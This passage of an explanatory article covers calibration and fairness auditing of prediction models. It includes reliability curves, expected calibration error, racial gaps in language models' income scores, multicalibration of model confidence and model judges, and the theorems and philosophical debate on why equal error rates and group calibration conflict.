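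Calibration also depends on what the audit counts as the true label. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an American algorithm used to choose patients for extra care. Its score was roughly calibrated for medical costs in each racial group. But Black patients incurred lower costs than equally ill white patients, so the score understated how ill Black patients were.

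### Reliability curves and expected calibration error

Exact scores rarely repeat often enough to check each one separately, so auditors sort cases into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, they plot the share of positives against the average score. The points form a reliability curve, which is a diagonal line if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Scores are too high where the points fall below the diagonal and too low where they fall above it. A fairness audit needs a separate curve for each group. In the example, at a score of 0.6, the curve for A is at 0.45 and the curve for B is at 0.75.

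The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a curve in one number. For group g,

ECE(g) = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × | average score in bin m − share of positives in bin m |,

where nₘ is the number of the group's cases in bin m, and n is the group's total. If the 200 comments were the whole test set, the ECE would be 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and zero for the two together.

A and B have the same ECE even though their errors go in opposite directions, because ECE uses absolute values. An audit that published only the ECE for each group would make the filter look equally fair to both. Cruz and colleagues also calculate a signed calibration error, the average score minus the share of positives. It is +0.15 for A and −0.15 for B.

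### Risk scores and confidence in an answer

Researchers who study language models use "calibration" to describe two kinds of estimate. The first is a risk score, which estimates the chance of an outcome, such as a person earning more than $50,000. Even the best possible predictor would often give middling scores, because people with the same age, job and education earn different amounts. The second is confidence in an answer, which is the estimated chance that the model's own reply is correct. A factual question has a fixed answer, so a model with complete knowledge would always give the right answer with full confidence.

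A risk score for a yes-or-no outcome can be converted into a confidence by taking the probability of whichever answer the model picks. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 then both become a confidence of 0.7, which can hide errors in the scores. Suppose the filter gives 100 comments about B a score of 0.7, and 80 of them are toxic. It gives another 100 a score of 0.3, and 40 of those are toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, it classifies 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second correctly. That is 70% overall, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its scores understate toxicity by 10 percentage points in both sets. When a model makes predictions about people, an audit should compare the scores themselves with the outcomes.

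A pooled check of a model's confidence can miss large differences in calibration between groups. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The pooled reliability curve was close to the diagonal. But when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for less famous people, which may explain part of the difference between nationalities.

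### Predicting incomes from census records

Cruz and colleagues also used their census test to measure calibration. They tested 17 models, with 2 billion to 141 billion parameters, on descriptions of 160,000 people from a 2018 survey, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000. Each description gave ten facts, including age, occupation, education, working hours and race. They gave every model both the multiple-choice question and the request for a number.

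Eight of the models came in both a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for incomes.

| Model | Base, multiple choice | Tuned, multiple choice | Base, number | Tuned, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Not available | 0.24 | Not available | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
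| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The logistic regression in the same test had an ECE of 0.03, and XGBoost, a stronger statistical model, had an ECE of 0.00. With multiple-choice questions, no language model had an ECE close to either of these, although most ranked people better than the regression did.

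Instruction tuning made multiple-choice calibration worse for six of the eight pairs. The base models' scores clustered around 0.5, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, with an AUC of 0.86. But its base version was underconfident by 0.07 on average, and its tuned version was overconfident by 0.22.

The tuned models' scores were spread out even when the models had too little information to predict the answer. In one test, Cruz and colleagues first gave the base and tuned versions of Mixtral 8x7B only each person's place of birth and race, which are a poor basis for guessing income, and then added more facts. Both versions were less confident with fewer facts, but the standard deviation of the tuned version's scores never fell below 0.16, while the base version's never rose above 0.06.

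Asking for a number lowered the ECE of eight of the nine tuned models. Cruz and colleagues conclude from all five of their census tasks that instruction tuning generally improves the calibration of these stated numbers. The income results are less clear, since tuning improved calibration in only four of the eight pairs of base and tuned models.

Good calibration on one task didn't carry over to others. Every task had at least one well-calibrated model, but it was a different model each time. A low calibration error also didn't always mean that a model's scores were informative. When the tuned Gemma 2B was asked for the probability that a person had recently moved house, its ECE was only 0.02, but its AUC was 0.50, so its scores separated movers from non-movers no better than chance.

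### Racial gaps in the income scores

Cruz and colleagues drew separate reliability curves for Asian, Black and white people. The tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps. When an Asian person and a Black person had the same true chance of a high income, the Black person's score was lower by an average of 0.17 with Mixtral and 0.13 with Yi. If a lender used Mixtral and approved everyone who scored at least 0.5, an Asian applicant who scored 0.55 would get a loan, while a Black applicant with the same true chance of a high income might score 0.38 and be refused.

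The other models had smaller gaps, and some base models had gaps in the opposite direction. Asking GPT-4o mini for a number reduced both its overall error and the differences between racial groups.

The models don't seem to have relied much on the stated race. Cruz and colleagues shuffled each fact among people to measure how much the ranking depended on it, and race mattered least on average. But a score that ignores the group can still be wrong by different amounts in different groups. Suppose the toxicity filter gave every comment a score of 0.2. It would pass any identity-swap test, and with equal numbers of comments about A and B it would be perfectly calibrated overall. But 10% of comments about A are toxic and 30% of comments about B are, so the score would be 10 percentage points too high for A and 10 too low for B.

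Cruz and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with incomes. Base models pulled every score towards the middle, which overrated low earners, who were disproportionately Black, and underrated high earners, who were disproportionately Asian. Tuned models pushed scores to the extremes and had the opposite effect. This could explain differences in the groups' average errors, but it can't by itself explain the gaps of 0.17 and 0.13, which are between people with the same chance of a high income.

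Modenesi and colleagues designed an audit that separates the two causes. It sorts cases into sets that are similar in whatever predicts the outcome, and compares the groups' average errors within each set. They tried it on synthetic data from the algorithm that chose patients for extra care, after converting its score into a prediction of chronic illness. They detected no overall error, but the score underpredicted illness in a set that held a third of the records and overpredicted it elsewhere. Black patients were overrepresented in the underpredicted set, and average errors also differed between Black and white patients within it. Correcting the score for the sickest patients, whatever their race, would therefore have removed only part of the problem. The algorithm was conventional, but the method needs only predictions, outcomes and facts about each case, so it would work for a prompted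 classifier too.

### What newer models show

The racial gaps in income scores come from models that are several generations old, so the gaps in current models may be larger or smaller. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, but they measured calibration across kinds of question rather than demographic groups.

In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested 12 base models from the Qwen 3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four benchmarks. They used part of the data to learn which kinds of input made each model overconfident or underconfident, and measured its calibration on the rest. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the calibration error in the worse-calibrated region of inputs was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error. These regions held 41% of the test cases on average. In several families, calibration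 varied more between inputs as the models got larger.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case much like the example of the 200 comments. They estimated how likely the reasoning model Qwen3-8B was to be right and corrected the estimates for each topic. Across 87 answers about computer security, the average estimate was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the estimates looked well calibrated. But the average was about 76% both for the 34 questions where the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning and for the other 53. The model got only 17 of the 34 right, compared with 48 of the 53.

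### When the ECE is wrong

The choice of bins can hide errors. Suppose 50 comments score 0.61 and 80% of them are toxic, while another 50 score 0.69 and 50% are toxic. If one bin covers 0.6 to 0.7, its average score is 0.65 and its share of toxic comments is 65%. The bin adds nothing to the ECE, although the scores in each set are off by 19 points. Bins of equal width are especially crude when most scores are close to 1, because nearly every case ends up in the last bin. Some auditors instead use bins that each hold the same number of cases. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid bins by using SmoothECE, which averages the errors of cases with nearby scores.

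Small groups tend to have a higher ECE even if their scores are perfectly calibrated. In a bin of ten cases, the share of positives will differ from the average score by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling out. If calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten bins give an ECE of about 0.10 for a group of 100 cases and about 0.01 for a group of 10,000. An auditor who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the classifier was ten times worse for the smaller group. To account for this, auditors can draw random labels using the scores as probabilities, recalculate the ECE many times, and check whether the real figure is unusually high. Modenesi and colleagues do not test a comparison unless each group has at least 100 cases, with at least ten expected positives and ten expected negatives.

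Tied scores can make a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Suppose an auditor tests the useless but calibrated filter that gives every comment about A a score of 0.1 and every comment about B a score of 0.3. The auditor has 100 comments about each group, in a file that lists the toxic ones first, and sorts each group's comments by score into ten equal bins. Because all the scores in a group are tied, many sorting programs leave the comments in their original order. B's first three bins then contain only toxic comments, with an error of 0.7 each, and the other seven contain only harmless ones, with an error of 0.3 each. The measured ECE is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 for B and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 for A. The correct value is zero for both, so the order of the file causes the entire 24-point gap.

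In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) found this fault in an earlier version of the paper, which had reported significant differences in the calibration of deepfake image detectors by gender, age and skin appearance. The scores had gone through isotonic regression, a recalibration method that produces many ties and sometimes gives every image the same score. In one test, every image scored 0.838 and 83.0% of the images were fake, so the correct ECE was 0.008, but the faulty calculation gave 0.268.

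Biswas fixed the calculation by breaking ties at random. Every subgroup's error fell by a factor of two to four, and none of the gaps could still be distinguished from zero. The test covered only 70 people, so this doesn't show that the detector is equally calibrated for everyone. For age, the gap between the worst group and the overall figure was 4.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 6.2.

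The same fault could easily affect audits of language models. Cruz and colleagues found that a model tends to use only a few different values when it states its probability as a number. These stated numbers are often the only scores an outside auditor can get. Cruz and colleagues' main ECE figures should be unaffected, because equal-width bins keep tied scores together.

### Multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for comments about women and for comments about Muslims, but not for comments about Muslim women. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every one of a chosen collection of groups, including groups that overlap. In practice the requirement is approximate. The version in Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, sets a tolerance α and requires, for every group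 g,

Σᵥ P(S = v | g) × (v − P(Y = 1 | S = v, g))² < α / P(g),

where the sum runs over the possible scores v, and P(g) is the group's share of all cases. The left side is the group's average squared calibration error.

Dividing by P(g) makes the requirement looser for small groups. With α = 0.001, the typical error can be up to 4.5 points (the square root of 0.002) in a group with half of the cases, and up to 32 points in a group with 1% of them. Multicalibration therefore guarantees very little for small groups unless α is tiny, which requires a lot of data.

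If the groups don't overlap, it is enough to correct the scores in each one separately, as Chen and colleagues did with groups of similar questions. With overlapping groups, a correction for one can spoil another. The standard algorithm therefore makes one small correction, or patch, at a time:

1. Round every score to a fixed grid, such as multiples of 0.05.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, find the difference between the share of positives and the score.
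3. Square each difference and multiply it by that combination's share of all the cases. Pick the combination with the largest result.
4. Add its difference to the scores of the cases in it, and round them to the grid again.
5. Repeat until every group is within the tolerance.

In the earlier example, 200 comments have a score of 0.6. Of these, 45 of the 100 comments about A are toxic, as are 75 of the 100 about B. Suppose the collection of groups also includes quotations, and that 50 of the comments about B quote someone else, 30 of them toxic. None of the comments about A are quotations. The table shows each patch and the mean squared difference between score and label after it. This difference is 0.240 before the first patch.

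| Patch | Comments corrected | Old score | Share toxic | New score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About A | 0.60 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.229 |
| 2 | About B | 0.60 | 75% | 0.75 | 0.218 |
| 3 | Quotations | 0.75 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| 4 | About B, still at 0.75 | 0.75 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.206 |

The quotations had the right score at the start, but the second patch made it wrong. The third patch restored it but left the score for the remaining comments about B too low, so the algorithm needed a fourth. The algorithm must eventually stop because every patch lowers the squared error. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of 4/α² rounds.

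Patching corrects the scores without changing the language model, but it requires labelled examples from every group. It also requires knowing which groups each new case belongs to, which is easy when groups are defined by who a comment mentions and much harder when they are defined by who wrote it. Patching does not make error rates equal, and equal error rates usually conflict with group calibration when base rates differ.

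### Multicalibrating a model's confidence

Detommaso and colleagues used multicalibration to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. They asked four models, all small and now old, whether their own answers were true, and used the probability each model gave to "True" as the score. The groups were clusters of similar questions, or categories that a language model assigned, such as mathematics.

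On all six benchmarks, the standard algorithm had a higher mean squared error than a single correction for everyone. After a few rounds it was fitting patches to very small sets of cases, where the share of correct answers was mostly noise. Detommaso and colleagues therefore patched larger sets, such as all the scores in a group below a certain value, and used a smoother correction. They also stopped when a set was too small or when the error on separate data no longer fell.

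The modified algorithm beat the single correction on five of the six benchmarks, but never by more than about 0.005. Most of the improvement in overall error came from ordinary calibration.

The benefit was clearer within topics. For questions about law, the average squared calibration error was 0.126 before any correction, 0.048 after the single correction and 0.009 after the modified algorithm. These are typical errors of about 36, 22 and 9 percentage points. The modified algorithm had the lowest error of any method in 10 of the 16 topics, but for religion its error was 0.064, compared with 0.033 for the single correction.

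Multicalibration covers only the groups in the collection, so it can miss differences within them. Fedorova and colleagues had already multicalibrated their scores by topic when they found the difference between the 34 computer security answers and the other 53. Adding groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, lowered the mean squared error by a further 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks. An audit of decisions about people could similarly miss a difference between speakers of different dialects, for example, if its collection included race and gender but not dialect.

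### Multicalibrating model judges

A model judge is a language model that reads two answers to the same question and predicts which one a person would prefer. Judges are known to favor answers in a particular position, longer answers, and answers from models in their own family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration in a group of answer pairs. For example, a judge that favors longer answers gives the longer answer too high a probability of being preferred, so its scores are miscalibrated for pairs whose answers differ in length.

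The method, CallM, takes the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. It passes both to MCGrad, a multicalibration program that searches for miscalibrated groups without a list of them. The tests used five collections of human preferences, with Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. The error measure sorts each group's cases by score, keeps a running total of the differences between label and score, and takes the range of that total.

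CallM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. Many of those methods use no human labels, which gives CallM an advantage, but CallM also beat ordinary calibration methods that had the same labels. The judge's accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

When the program also received each pair's groups (its position, length and family), the error for length fell by another third on average. The remaining error for position also depended on the amount of data. It was 2.6% in the largest collection, which had 73,900 pairs, and 12.5% in the smallest, which had 709.

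*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* warns that lower calibration error doesn't guarantee fairness, partly because the method inherits any faults in the human labels. If raters preferred longer answers just because they were longer, a perfectly multicalibrated judge would accurately predict that preference and keep rewarding length.

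## Why equal error rates and group calibration conflict

The toxicity filter in the running example removes 5% of the harmless comments about A and 15% of those about B. Its marks are about equally reliable for both groups, with a PPV of 64% for A and 70% for B. When base rates differ, a platform generally can't make the error rates equal and also keep the marks equally reliable. Two papers that followed the dispute over COMPAS proved this, one for verdicts and the other for scores.

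### The identity for verdicts

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a group's base rate p and any two of its PPV, FNR and FPR determine the third. In a group of N comments, pN are toxic, and the filter catches (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every toxic comment it catches, it also marks (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N harmless comments gives

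FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the first factor makes their FPRs differ. The table applies the identity to the toxicity filter's base rates of 10% for A and 30% for B.

| Equal for both groups | What must differ | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 70%, FNR of 20% | FPR | 3.8% | 14.7% |
| FPR of 10%, FNR of 20% | PPV | 47% | 77% |
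| PPV of 70%, FPR of 3.8% | FNR | 20% | 79% |

Any two of the three rates can be equal, at least in this example. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) likewise states that equal opportunity in its original sense (equal true positive rates) is compatible with equal PPVs. The last row is the least attractive option, because the filter would miss nearly four-fifths of the toxic comments about B.

In the first row, B's FPR is 3.9 times A's. This is the ratio of the groups' base-rate odds (3/7 for B and 1/9 for A), so it would be the same for any PPV and FNR that the two groups share. A better filter would still shrink the gap in percentage points. With a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5% in both groups, the FPRs would be 0.6% for A and 2.1% for B, a gap of less than 2 percentage points instead of 11.

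The identity also explains much of the COMPAS result. With base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, equal PPVs and equal FNRs would have made the FPR for Black defendants 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which raised the ratio by a factor of 1.4, and its PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants, which lowered the ratio by about 15%. Chouldechova found that PPVs were roughly equal at every cutoff from 4 upwards, while the error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs.

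A filter can be calibrated in each group and still have unequal PPVs. Suppose it marks every comment that scores above 0.5, and the marked comments all score either 0.6 or 0.9, with both scores calibrated in each group. If 80% of the marked comments about group A score 0.6 and 80% of those about group B score 0.9, the PPVs are 66% for A and 84% for B.

### The proof for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) covers three conditions. The first is group calibration. The second is that truly negative cases have the same average score in each group, and the third is the same requirement for truly positive cases. The second and third are versions of equal FPRs and equal FNRs that don't depend on a threshold.

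The first step of the proof is to show that calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate. If 100 comments about A each have a score of 0.6, their scores add up to 60, and calibration means that 60 of them are toxic. The same is true at every other score, so a group's scores add up to its number of toxic comments.

Let x be the average score of harmless comments and y the average score of toxic ones. The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Each group's average score is then a weighted average of x and y, so

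A: 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1

B: 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3.

The first equation gives y = 1 − 9x. Substituting this into the second gives 0.3 − 2x = 0.3, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every harmless comment must score 0 and every toxic one 1, so the filter is perfect. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be many other solutions.

All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that all three can approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a language model, a regression or a panel of human moderators.

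### Equal error rates at one threshold

The theorem concerns average scores, so it doesn't rule out a calibrated score that has equal error rates at a particular threshold. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that such classifiers exist. To turn the second row of the table into an example, suppose the filter gives 170 of the 1,000 comments about A a score of 0.47 and the rest 0.02, and gives 310 of the 1,000 comments about B a score of 0.77 and the rest 0.09. Before rounding, each score equals the share of toxic comments among those given that score, so the scores are calibrated in each group. At a threshold of 0.4, the FPR is 10% and the FNR is 20% in both groups.

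This filter satisfies equalized odds and group calibration with a single threshold. But its PPVs differ, as Chouldechova's identity requires, at 47% for A and 77% for B, and harmless comments have an average score of 0.07 for A and 0.16 for B. The equal error rates also depend on the choice of threshold. If the platform raised it to 0.5, the filter would mark no comments about A but would mark the same comments about B as before.

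Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that a classifier can sometimes equalise one of the average scores across groups and stay calibrated, but it cannot equalise two. They also found that no method of equalising one score this way does better than randomising a share of an existing classifier's predictions. Randomising would give some people less accurate scores by chance, to make the averages equal.

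### An accounting identity

An auditor who can't have every criterion satisfied may want to know how large the violations have to be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated their total. The result requires scores that are calibrated when the groups are pooled, but not necessarily within each group. Then

w₁ × (score gap among toxic comments) + w₀ × (score gap among harmless comments) + Σ w(z) × (toxicity gap at score z) = MSE × [P(B | toxic) − P(B | harmless)].

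Each gap is group B's value minus group A's. The first two gaps compare the groups' average scores. The third measures miscalibration by comparing the share of comments that are toxic in each group among comments with the same score z. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores. Each weight is the set's share of all comments multiplied by A's share and B's share of that set, so a set made up almost entirely of one group has little weight.

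In the running example, 75% of the toxic comments (300 of 400) and 43.75% of the harmless ones (700 of 1,600) are about B, a difference of 0.3125. With a mean squared error of 0.10, the violations therefore have to add up to about 0.031.

That number is hard to interpret without the weights, which are 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0375 for toxic comments and about 0.197 for harmless ones. If the score is calibrated in both groups, and the score gap between groups is the same for toxic and harmless comments, the average score must be 13 points higher for B than for A among both kinds of comment. If the score has no such gaps, it must be miscalibrated. Comments about B would have to be toxic more often than comments about A with the same score, by a weighted average of at least 12.5 points.

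The next table gives the total for three simple filters. The first two appeared in the previous section as examples of poor scores, and the third is the four-score filter above.

| Filter | Mean squared error | Total | From miscalibration | From score gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every comment 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| Gives every comment its group's base rate | 0.150 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.047 |
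| Has four scores, with equal error rates at 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.027 |

The two filters that can't tell toxic comments from harmless ones within a group have the largest total violation. The total rises and falls with the score's mean squared error, so a change that leaves that error the same can only replace one kind of violation with another. A filter can classify a larger share of comments correctly without lowering this error.

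Elzayn and Goldin tested this on COMPAS data and three other public datasets. Giving the models more information about each person lowered the squared error and the total violation. Standard fairness methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another. They also tended to raise the total because they made the predictions less accurate.

A small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is small, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. A filter could score toxic comments about group B too low and harmless ones too high, and the two gaps could add up to zero. Auditors therefore need to report each gap separately.

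The conflict is also less strict when the true label is a quantity, such as an essay grade. Elzayn and Goldin give an example in which outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half, but within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, but the score is calibrated in both groups, and people with the same outcome get the same score whatever their group.

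### Scores that are not calibrated

The accounting identity doesn't apply directly to most raw scores from prompted classifiers, because they aren't calibrated even when the groups are pooled. Suppose a filter gives every comment a score of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.2, so the right side of the identity is 0.2 × 0.3125 = 0.0625. The left side is only 0.05, all from the miscalibration term, because there are no gaps in average scores. Recalibrating the score to 0.2 for every comment makes both sides 0.05.

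An auditor can recalibrate the scores on pooled data before using the identity, as Elzayn and Goldin did in their experiments. The instruction-tuned models in the census test, with calibration errors as high as 0.63, would need this step. The result then applies to the recalibrated scores, not to a system that makes decisions with the raw ones.

Elzayn and Goldin extend the identity to any binary classifier by giving every marked case the overall PPV as its score, and every unmarked case the share of unmarked cases that are truly positive. These scores are calibrated by construction. For the example filter they are 0.68 and 0.05, with a mean squared error of 0.089, so the identity's total is 0.028. The FPR gap accounts for 0.012 of this and the PPV gap for 0.003. The remaining 0.013 comes from unmarked comments, 9% of which are toxic for group B and 2% for group A. If the platform closed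 the FPR gap without lowering the squared error, the contributions of the other gaps would have to grow by 0.012 in total.

### Error rates and the spread of risk

The theorems don't settle which criterion an auditor should give up. Some critics argue that unequal error rates are often not a fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, start from how a decision-maker should set a threshold. If wrongly removing a comment is four times as bad as leaving up a toxic one, the platform should remove a comment only if it is at least 80% likely to be toxic. If each kind of error is equally bad in every group, the same threshold is right for every group.

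When scores are accurate and every group has the same threshold, error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group. A group with many cases just above the threshold will have many false positives, while a group whose scores are mostly close to 0 or 1 will have few. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Error rates average over all the cases on each side of the threshold, whereas discrimination means applying a different standard to people at the threshold.

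In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of such an arrest and supposed that the best policy was to detain everyone above 25%. The best way to equalise the false positive rates was to use a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these the other way round, but describe white defendants as facing the stricter standard.) Courts would then detain white defendants with risks between 17% and 25%, whom the 25% rule would release, and release Black defendants with higher risks, between 25% and 31%. If most victims of violent crime know the offender, much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black communities.

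A higher FPR for a group doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts less well for that group. The AUC of these predictions was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the FPRs by making the predictions for Black defendants worse. They gave low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same middling score, which left fewer of them above the threshold. By the time the FPRs were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

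A false positive rate (FPR) can also fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose police start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, and judges release them all because they are unlikely to commit violence. The number of false positives stays the same, but the number of defendants who don't reoffend rises, so the FPR for Black defendants falls.

These arguments assume that the estimated risks are about as good as the available information allows. An outside auditor of a prompted classifier usually can't assume that. The gap between groups in the earlier example came from the filter misreading quoted insults, a mistake that a better filter wouldn't make.

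### Long and Hedden against equal error rates

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves, using the example of a teacher who grades two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, two of them wrongly, and 20 in Section 2, four of them wrongly, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But the false positive rate, which is the share of A papers that get a B, is 10% in Section 1 and 40% in Section 2.

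A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that they were four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an equally good student in Section 1. Long accepts that the student can complain about the error but denies that the grading was unfair to Section 2, because the same rubric applied to everyone and a B was equally reliable in both sections.

The student's complaint is more plausible than Long allows. Going by the numbers, 18 of the 20 As in Section 1 are correct, but only six of the 10 in Section 2, so an A does not mean the same thing in both. If Section 2's best papers were harder to recognise, the teacher may have treated each paper as any other section's teacher would have. But if the teacher read Section 2 with lower expectations, the student is right. The error rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether a given paper would have got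 the same grade in the other section, as an identity-swap test does.

Long's own account of fairness is based on thresholds. A threshold reflects how bad a decision-maker considers each kind of error, and a miscalibrated score changes it without the decision-maker noticing. If a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and a 60% risk for Black defendants, detaining everyone with an 8 would hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. Long accepts that different thresholds may be justified if jail does more harm to one group, but that reason has nothing to do with base rates. Requiring equal FPRs can also hurt the group it is meant to help. If a programme gave money to people with a high risk of rearrest, equal FPRs would require Black defendants to be at higher risk than white defendants to receive it.

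Long also suggests that equal FPRs appeal to people partly because of wording, since people can describe both criteria as equal rates of wrong predictions. This confusion appears in Deborah Hellman's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The survey defines the false positive rate as the share of people predicted to have a trait who don't have it. That share is one minus the PPV, so equal "false positive rates" in this sense would mean equal PPVs.

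*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives an example in which two groups have equal base rates but different error rates. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No better prediction is possible, and the algorithm does not use the room assignments.

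| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm violates all of them except group calibration. Since it treats nobody unfairly because of their room, Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. (The accounting identity gives a total of zero here, because base rates are equal. The average scores of people whose coins land heads and of those whose coins land tails differ between the rooms by 17 points, but in opposite directions.)

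The example is a convincing argument against the claim that equal error rates are always required. It is less helpful to someone auditing a toxicity filter, because comments aren't labelled with their true chance of being toxic. Hedden acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how coins land, and that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the coin case doesn't apply to most current decision systems, and some of the rejected criteria might be necessary for those systems.

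### Hellman's defence of error rates

Error rates matter in practice mainly because they describe what happens to people who did nothing wrong. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone rated high risk. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is then the extra time multiplied by the FPR gap. With two extra years and ProPublica's FPRs, the difference is about five months.

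In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) defends error rates by distinguishing belief from action. The PPV helps someone decide what to believe about a person with a given score. Hellman argues that it is the wrong kind of measure because fairness is usually about how to treat people.

In Hellman's example, a medical test is used on 100 members of each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Among people who test positive, 75% of Greens and 76% of Blues are sick. Among those who test negative, 70% of Greens and 72% of Blues are healthy. But the test gives a false positive to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues, and it misses 9% of sick Greens and 58% of sick Blues. If parole decisions had the same error rates, most innocent Greens would be held and most dangerous Blues would go free.

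Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of FPR to FNR, which is 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. Different ratios suggest that the decision-maker is trading off the two errors differently for each group. For the running filter, the ratios are 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. Hellman regards unequal ratios as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the algorithm is adding to an earlier injustice, but not as unfair in themselves.

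Hellman and Hedden both treat unequal error rates as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is. In Hedden's coin example, the ratios differ (3 in Room A and 1 in Room B) without any unfairness. Hellman would have to answer that real groups are rarely like the rooms, which is plausible for policing but needs checking in each case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other philosophers' criteria that an auditor could combine with error rates. Babic and Johnson King argue that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group, and they treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that the decision-maker does not. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonable losses for others. Their criterion is practical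 because an auditor can test it by looking for a better model.

### Doubts about calibration

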